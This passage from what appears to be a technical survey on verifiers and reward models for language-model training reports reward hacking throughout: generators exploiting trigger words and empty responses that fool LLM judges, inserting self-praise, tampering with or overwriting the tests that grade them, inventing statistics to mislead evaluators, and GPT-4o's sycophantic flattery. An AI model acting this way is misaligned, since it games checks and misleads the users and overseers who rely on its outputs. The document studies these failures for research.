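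*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) corrupted its answer keys in a similar way, replacing correct answers with the most common wrong answer among 96 samples. Qwen models improved on new problems even when nearly all their training answers were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had fitted the wrong answers.

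Systematic false negatives mostly slow training down. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues had a verifier reject every answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B then switched to Chinese, while OLMo3-7B padded its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both models then improved at the task. A generator can learn to avoid such an error because a correct answer in another form still earns the reward. If the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, however, no form of answer earns the reward, and the generator learns nothing about that subject.

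### False positives that the generator can trigger

For their main experiments, Egashira and colleagues used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because they could generate unlimited problems with known answers. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%. The table gives each model's accuracy after 500 training steps with different planted errors.

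| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
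| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the verifier accepted near misses, accuracy rose but plateaued well below that of the clean run. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting almost everything, so all outputs in a group had the same reward and the generator had nothing to learn from.

The two trigger words had such different effects because each led models to answer in a different way. Models rewarded for "Certainly" started with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote a program and made up its output, since they had no way to run it. For the sum above, one of these models answered −33.0534 instead of 79.637.

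Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage. They compute each output's advantage from the true verdicts, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger. In a group of eight outputs, two of them correct, each correct output has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If three outputs contain the trigger and one of those is correct, the conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58)/3, or about +0.19. If all three are wrong, it is −0.58.

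A further experiment tested 51 short phrases as triggers, with a separate training run for each. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs at the start and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it led the model to repeat its instructions endlessly, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. The reward for correct answers eliminated the phrase before it could spread, and accuracy reached 89%. With "to the result", which was common and had a conditional advantage of +0.27, accuracy levelled off at 68%.

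The trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" earned the false reward only half the time, the generator did not exploit it and training was almost normal. At 80%, training was much slower, and the Qwen model's accuracy began to collapse before recovering. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the conditional advantage depends on the true verdicts and not on how often the trigger works. A more likely reason is that a correct solution always earns the reward, so once the generator can solve most problems, it earns the reward more often by solving them than by using a trigger that fails half the time.

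Occasional use of a correct verifier helps, but how much depends on the error. With one on every tenth training step, errors that had made training plateau only delayed it. With the "python" trigger, this slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it, which required a correct verifier on every second step. Even then, the generator usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The flawed verifier accepted all of these outputs, so the generator learned only from the steps with the correct verifier.

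### What happens with real judges

Planted triggers are artificial, but language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found one when a training run collapsed, as they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each output with a reference answer. The generator's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", yet the judge accepted them. By Gupta and Joshi's account, 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought process:".

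Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time, Llama-3-70B 80.6%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. Asking the judge to reason first and then taking a majority vote did not reliably help. On school-level maths, it raised the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 87.6% to 95.5%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, cut the rate on those problems to zero. On more general questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on another.

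A generator can also influence a judge by praising its own work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a generator to predict how a computer environment responds to an action, such as what a terminal prints after a command. A judge scored the predictions on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency. The generator began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making its predictions more accurate.

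The team responded in three ways. They added a rule checker that gave a right-or-wrong reward wherever a program could check the prediction, and combined the judge's scores with the checker's at a ratio of 9 to 1. They had the judge require an exact match for content with only one correct form, so praise there earned nothing. They also showed the judge only the extracted prediction, which hid any self-praise in the generator's reasoning.

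Both of these failures are visible in the outputs, but *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) describes one that is harder to notice. Lin trained models that answer questions about images, using two versions of Gemini as verifiers. The model wrote four answers to each question, the verifier scored them without seeing the correct answer, and DPO trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. On MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, one combination of model and verifier gained 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 on new ones. On MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, six combinations gained an average of 3.52 points on the training questions but lost 1.42 on new ones.

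The verifier's errors were only part of the problem. When Lin ranked the answers by their true correctness instead, the gain on new MMMU questions was still just 0.80 points, so little of what the models learned carried over even with correct rankings. The verifier's errors turned that small gain into a small loss. In DPO, ranking a wrong answer above a correct one is particularly harmful because, at the start of training, the resulting update is the exact opposite of the correct one. Mistaken pairs also gain influence as the generator comes to favour the correct answer, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the generator ranks in the opposite order.

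To fix this, Lin kept only the pairs in which the verifier gave the preferred answer a score of at least 0.9. On new questions, the average result went from a loss of 1.42 points to a gain of 0.98, and all six pairings did better than with unfiltered training. Selecting pairs by the gap between the two scores made the preferred answers less accurate, because a gap can be large just because the other answer was terrible. The differences are small for a test of 200 questions, and most pairings were trained only once, but the results are consistent enough to make the filter's effect fairly credible.

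### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

A developer would normally choose a verifier by its accuracy on a fixed set of labeled outputs. This test rules out very poor judges, but above some minimum accuracy it becomes much less useful. Yan and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a generator worse, while those at 92% or more improved it. The verifier xVerify is far more accurate than a common rule checker on fixed answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained generator by only 0.8 points.

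One reason is that the test set doesn't contain the outputs that the model will learn to produce during training. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human verdicts on ordinary solutions more closely than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, scoring 0.88 against 0.80 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement. But it accepted Zhao and colleagues' empty responses about five times as often as the smaller model did. Qwen2.5-72B would therefore have scored higher on a test set of genuine attempts, even though it was easier to fool.

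The generator's ordinary mistakes also change during training. In one comparison, a verifier working without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. The comparison used different generators rather than one generator at different stages of training, but training is meant to make a weak generator stronger. Plesner and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring their judges on the outputs of the models those judges were training. When a 30-billion-parameter judge replaced unit tests, the best validation score was 0.871, close to the clean run's 0.900. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was only 0.704. Each result comes from one run, and the two judges differed in both the number and kinds of errors they made.

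An overall error rate also doesn't show which errors the verifier makes. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the true value with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start but led to lower accuracy, apparently because it pushed the generator towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

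A verifier that ruins one generator can be harmless to another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" during training, so the trigger that ruined the other models had no effect on it. A developer could use the conditional advantage to predict some of these problems, but computing it requires true verdicts, which developers with a learned verifier tend to lack.

### Remedies tested during training

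Many proposed defences have only been evaluated on a fixed test. Zhao and colleagues, for example, took the first sentences of 20,000 solutions, labelled them wrong, and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting judges accepted less than 1% of the empty responses on average, but the team did not use them to train a generator. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

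In one of these, Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned a judge on short strings known to fool it. Across ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the method prevented all eight collapses that occurred with the original judge on two datasets. But a new search still found strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so a longer run or a different generator might also find them.

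Wu and Tang worked with a generator that could overwrite the program that evaluated it. They identified a pattern in the generator's internal activity associated with taking shortcuts, and during training they lowered the advantage of outputs in which the pattern was strong. The share of outputs that cheated fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern only after training, while the generator wrote its answers, left the cheating rate at 72.3%.

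If a verifier's errors are random, a developer can adjust the training update to compensate for them. This requires an estimate of how often the verifier rejects correct outputs, which the developer can get by, for instance, sending a tenth of the rejected outputs to a second verifier. The adjustment raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% in an experiment with planted false negatives, and added 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. No one has tested it against false positives that a generator can exploit. Zhu and Kang found that it failed on their wrong answer keys, even when they supplied the true error rates.

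### Mostly one family of models

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the studies were on maths, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. This matters because Qwen models can improve on maths even when the reward contains no information. *Spurious Rewards* found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse.

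One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that memorisation is only part of the explanation, and that tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well a model already suits the task. It found that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated faulty rewards on maths, and that both Qwen and Llama models did so on some kinds of logic puzzle. Under either explanation, the run that still worked with 40% of its rewards reversed is weaker evidence about the training method than it first appears.

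The bias may run in the opposite direction for exploitable errors. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests, and then trained the models with reinforcement learning. Two of the six, both Qwen models, soon cheated on most problems, while Llama-3.1-8B rarely or never did.

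## Reward models trained on human preferences

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, but a person who sees two versions can usually choose between them. Preference reward models learn from many such choices to score responses, and the scores serve as the reward for training.

The method came to language models from games and simulated robots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between short video clips of their behaviour. Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to summaries in 2020, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used it to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows written instructions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, trained a reward model on comparisons between outputs, and then used PPO to raise the fine-tuned model's score from the reward model.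 Much of the RLHF work since then follows the same steps. The 2017 work already showed one weakness of the method, when a robotic hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) cite this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

### From choices to scores

People disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so a reward model has to predict a probability and not a fixed winner. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs to the same prompt, then

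P(people prefer A to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Suppose two answers explain how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 69%. The loss is 0.37 if the person chooses A and 1.17 if they choose B. The size of the correction to the scores equals the probability that the model gave to the other outcome, which is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 0.69 if they choose B. DPO uses the same loss, with β times the change in an output's log-probability in place of the score.

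The predicted preferences depend only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself, and scores from two reward models are comparable only after being put on a common scale.

### The penalty for moving away

RLHF uses a KL penalty, as GRPO does, to keep the generator near outputs that the reward model can score reliably. For a single output y, the quantity that training tries to raise is, on average,

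r(y) − β × log( probability of y now / probability of y at the start )

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence. When β is 0.1, an output that has become ten times as probable receives a penalty of 0.23 points, so the change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the output highly enough to offset the penalty.

The choice of β also determines how much damage a scoring error can do. The best generator for this objective weights each output by exp(score/β), as in the derivation of DPO. Suppose the reward model scores one output half a point too high. Relative to correctly scored outputs, the generator then produces it about 1.6 times as often as it should when β is 1, and about 148 times as often when β is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a general form of this result, in which the effect of the reward model's errors grows exponentially as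 the penalty weakens, and uses it to explain why combining several reward models helps against reward hacking.

### Over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how far a generator can be optimized against a reward model's score before true quality falls. Having people judge outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model instead. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, scored 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the higher-scoring output in each pair was labeled as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They optimized the generator, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, using only the proxy's score, and tracked the gold score separately.

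They applied the proxy in two ways, by best-of-N selection and by reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator. With a and b as constants fitted to each case, the curves are

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

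reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for best-of-8 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second falls more gently and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000. It still predicted the gold score well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data.

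Their example shows what one of the smaller proxies, with 12 million parameters, was selecting for a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Outputs to choose from | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
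| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water damage vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold scores do not fall smoothly here, because the curves describe averages over many prompts. In the last row, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it is itself a flawed judge of riddles. Gao and colleagues compared two reward models, so their experiment does not measure how far a reward model is from what people want.

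Larger proxies were more robust. As the proxy grew, b shrank smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of its size, so the peak came later and higher. For reinforcement learning, a hardly changed with size. Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, and proxies trained on fewer barely beat chance. Repeating the same data did little. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

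The 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from the proxy than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it was already better at the start. Both reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that the larger generator did not exploit the proxy's flaws sooner, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

In these runs, the KL penalty had the same effect as training for fewer steps. It made the generator stop earlier along the same curve, without raising the gold score at any given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

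They also distinguish two causes of the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The first is random noise. If the proxy score were the true quality plus independent noise, part of each increase would be noise, or half of it if quality and noise were normally distributed with equal variance. The gold score would still rise, but more slowly. The second cause is that the generator reaches outputs where a pattern the proxy learned no longer holds, and only this can make the gold score fall. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops improving the answers.

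### Data, retraining and newer curves

Training without a separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality.

Fresh human comparisons are the obvious remedy, because they cover outputs the generator has since learned to write. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by b × d × log k. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from eight to sixteen. Wolf and colleagues later tested repeated retraining. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large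 Models* (2026), it slowed over-optimisation, but the gains shrank from round to round, which is consistent with the formula.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

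where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is well below log M, the generator leaves some of the reward model's information unused. If it is well above, the extra movement brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Constants aside, ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 40%.

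To test the dependence on M, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the square root is hard to confirm in that setting, though results with the larger proxies favoured it. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%, and growth in proportion to the square root of M explained 80%, so the data clearly ruled out both. The pattern held when they drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them. Like Gao and colleagues, they used no human judges. They selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed generator rather than training one.

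### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs that they rank correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a generator very slowly, because reinforcement learning depends on how much the scores differ. If the generator's usual outputs all score between 0.50 and 0.51, training reinforces the best of them hardly more than the worst.

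Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the reward variance, the variance of the scores over outputs the generator is likely to produce, is low. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The result holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score.

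In their main experiment, they used Pythia-2.8B as the generator and another reward model, ArmoRM, to define the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the generator's outputs and outputs from an existing dataset. They built a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on the same overall scale, they measured the following.

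| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the generator's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained only on the dataset's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

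The squeezed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gain from learned reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

After one pass, reward variance correlated with the improvement in true reward at 0.83, while accuracy on the generator's outputs correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations rest on a handful of rewards, including one designed to be accurate but slow to train with, so the negative correlation is not good evidence that accuracy is harmful. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance increased that model's own score the most but did not produce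 the best true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

In that experiment, the best reward model also differed from one generator to another. A reward model may give widely different scores to one generator's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's, so no single ranking of reward models holds for every generator. The main experiment used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation of the scores. That division enlarges small differences in score, so the effect may be weaker with GRPO.

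### Rewarding what persuades

Preference reward models learn from human judgments, which can depend on how an output reads, unlike the labels used to train a verifier on known answers. People tend to approve of answers that sound confident or agree with them, and they miss errors when they are short of time. If the reward model learns these biases, a generator can raise its score by becoming more persuasive, and the people who check its work will be susceptible to the same persuasion.

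*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on people. In one task, a generator based on Llama-2-7B answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a generator based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned extra pay for being right. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

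The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' replies. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled how the evaluators checked code. The table gives the change in approval and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, on questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training.

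| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. After training, the reading generator supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness does not explain their errors.

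These results need a large qualification because the code had serious faults, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred each. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two choices and the argument, without the story. The generator usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the main thing left for the generator to learn was persuasiveness. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

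They reran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories for both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the generator reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions.

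Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since a busy person can't read a long source for every answer. That is true of some human supervision, but their paper presents the setup as ordinary RLHF and does not mention that information was removed. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that when a validator lacks the information needed to judge correctness, training on its scores can produce wrong answers that people find more convincing. Such a validator has a J near zero for correctness but can still separate persuasive outputs from unpersuasive ones.

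### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty or usefulness. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

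OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several reward signals combined in reinforcement learning. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

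In ordinary RLHF, a paid evaluator typically compares two answers to someone else's question. A ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is rating a reply to their own message, often with no alternative to compare it with. Any flattery in the reply is therefore directed at the person rating it.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those that could delay a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but the trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on whether users liked the answers. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

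### What preferences contribute

The first argument for preference reward models is that there are few alternatives. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, advises developers to make a task checkable by a program whenever they can, because a program's scores are consistent, nearly free and harder to exploit. But the book accepts that programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness. Without human preferences, a developer would have to leave such tasks out of reinforcement learning or replace people's judgements with others, such as the generator's own.

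Human choices also supply information from outside the generator. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a generator with no comparisons gains nothing, however much it changes, because it cannot tell better outputs from worse ones. Each comparison adds a little information about what people value, including tone and relevance, which answer keys don't record. Even the thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update carried some of this information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI notes.

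A reward model trained on preferences can also provide a signal about correctness if it has the material it needs. In the rerun of Wen and colleagues' reading task, the 23-point gain came from a reward model trained on general chat preferences, with no answer key for the stories.

### Reward models that write their judgements

An ordinary preference reward model gives an output the same score every time. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes its judgement in words, as GenRM does. For each prompt, it writes principles for judging the answers, such as accuracy or clarity, then critiques each answer and scores it from 1 to 10.

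Its training uses human preferences differently from the Bradley-Terry loss. After initial fine-tuning on accepted samples, the model writes several judgements of the same answers. A judgement receives a reward of 1 if it gives the preferred answer the highest score, and −1 if it doesn't. GRPO then makes the successful judgements more likely. The human choice is used like the known answer to a maths problem, although it only records what someone preferred.

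Because the principles and critiques vary between samples, the model can judge the same answers many times and add up the scores. Thirty-two judgements turn a scale of 1 to 10 into one of 32 to 320, which can separate answers that would have tied. A second reward model can filter out poor judgements before the scores are added. Liu and colleagues compared these versions with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, using the same 27-billion-parameter base model and compatible training data. The columns give accuracy at picking the best answer in four sets of test problems.

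| Reward model | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements, filtered | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

DeepSeek-GRM had the higher average, but the Bradley-Terry model did better on both PPE sets. One of these tests whether a reward model can pick out correct answers, so written reasoning did not make the reward model a better verifier on that test. When DeepSeek-GRM did not write principles, its average for a single judgement fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

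These results all measure accuracy on fixed test sets, which poorly predicts how well a reward model trains a generator. Liu and colleagues left reinforcement learning with DeepSeek-GRM as the reward to future work. Generating thirty-two written judgements per output would also make such training require a lot of compute.

### Preference and correctness on the same task

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) expresses the objectives of RLHF and RLVR in the same form, so a researcher can swap the reward without changing the rest of the training.

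As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of their imitation of human approval. The generator became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This shows that their training method could improve a generator when the reward was right. For the reading task, however, the comparison between preferences and correctness is uneven, because the correctness reward came from an answer key, while the preference reward models had neither the key nor the story. The difference therefore reflects the information each validator had as well as what it had learned.

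## A proof verifier that trains a proof writer: DeepSeekMath-V2

Some problems have no final answer to compare with an answer key. A problem that asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes already states its conclusion, so a program that compared only conclusions would accept every attempt. When there is an answer key, it still doesn't check the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs. These models also often accept proofs with obvious flaws when used as judges, so they have little or no generation-verification gap to learn from.

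DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. The model writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and its training reward came from a learned verifier that graded proofs without reference solutions.

### Training the verifier

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, revising them over several rounds because its first attempts were short and full of errors. Mathematicians then scored a random sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or serious gap. A proof that relied on a published result without proving it could not get 1.

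The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes a critique that lists any faults, and ends with a score. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, then

verifier's reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

as long as the critique follows the required format. If the expert gave a proof 0, the verifier earns 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and nothing for a score of 1.

This reward has a loophole because it does not depend on whether the critique is correct. Suppose a proof by induction fails because one step does not hold for n = 2. A verifier that scores the proof 0 for that reason earns the full reward, but so does one that scores it 0 for a sign error that isn't there. The second critique would not help anyone repair the proof.

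To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, which checks critiques. Experts rated a set of the verifier's critiques 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings. It checks whether the faults in a critique exist and whether they justify the score. With m as its rating, the verifier's reward became

verifier's reward = (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

so the critique with the invented sign error now earns nothing. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Shao and colleagues also trained the verifier on the experts' ratings of critiques, so that one model could do both jobs.

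The rise to 0.96 would be more convincing if experts had rated the new critiques, because the ratings came from the meta-verifier and the verifier had been trained to raise them. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that rewarding critiques helps. It compares a proof verifier trained on its verdicts alone with one trained on how well its whole critique matched an expert's analysis. The first rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs and the second 72.1%. But the test had only 94 proofs, and the model that graded the critiques could see the expert's analysis, which makes grading much easier. In the STV experiments, a substitute meta-verifier had little effect.

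DeepSeek's meta-verifier also checks only for invented faults, not missed ones. It is instructed to accept a critique that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. The first part of the reward is supposed to penalise missed errors, but it does so only partly when the errors are minor. If a proof deserves 0.5, a verifier that calls it perfect earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A verifier that gives the right score but cites one real fault and one invented fault also earns 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

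### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

At first, the generator's reward was simply the verifier's score for its proof. But when Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore required an assessment after every proof, in the same format as the verifier's critiques, and rewarded both parts:

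generator's reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the rating of the generator's self-assessment. The table assumes that any faults the generator reports are real.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
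| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
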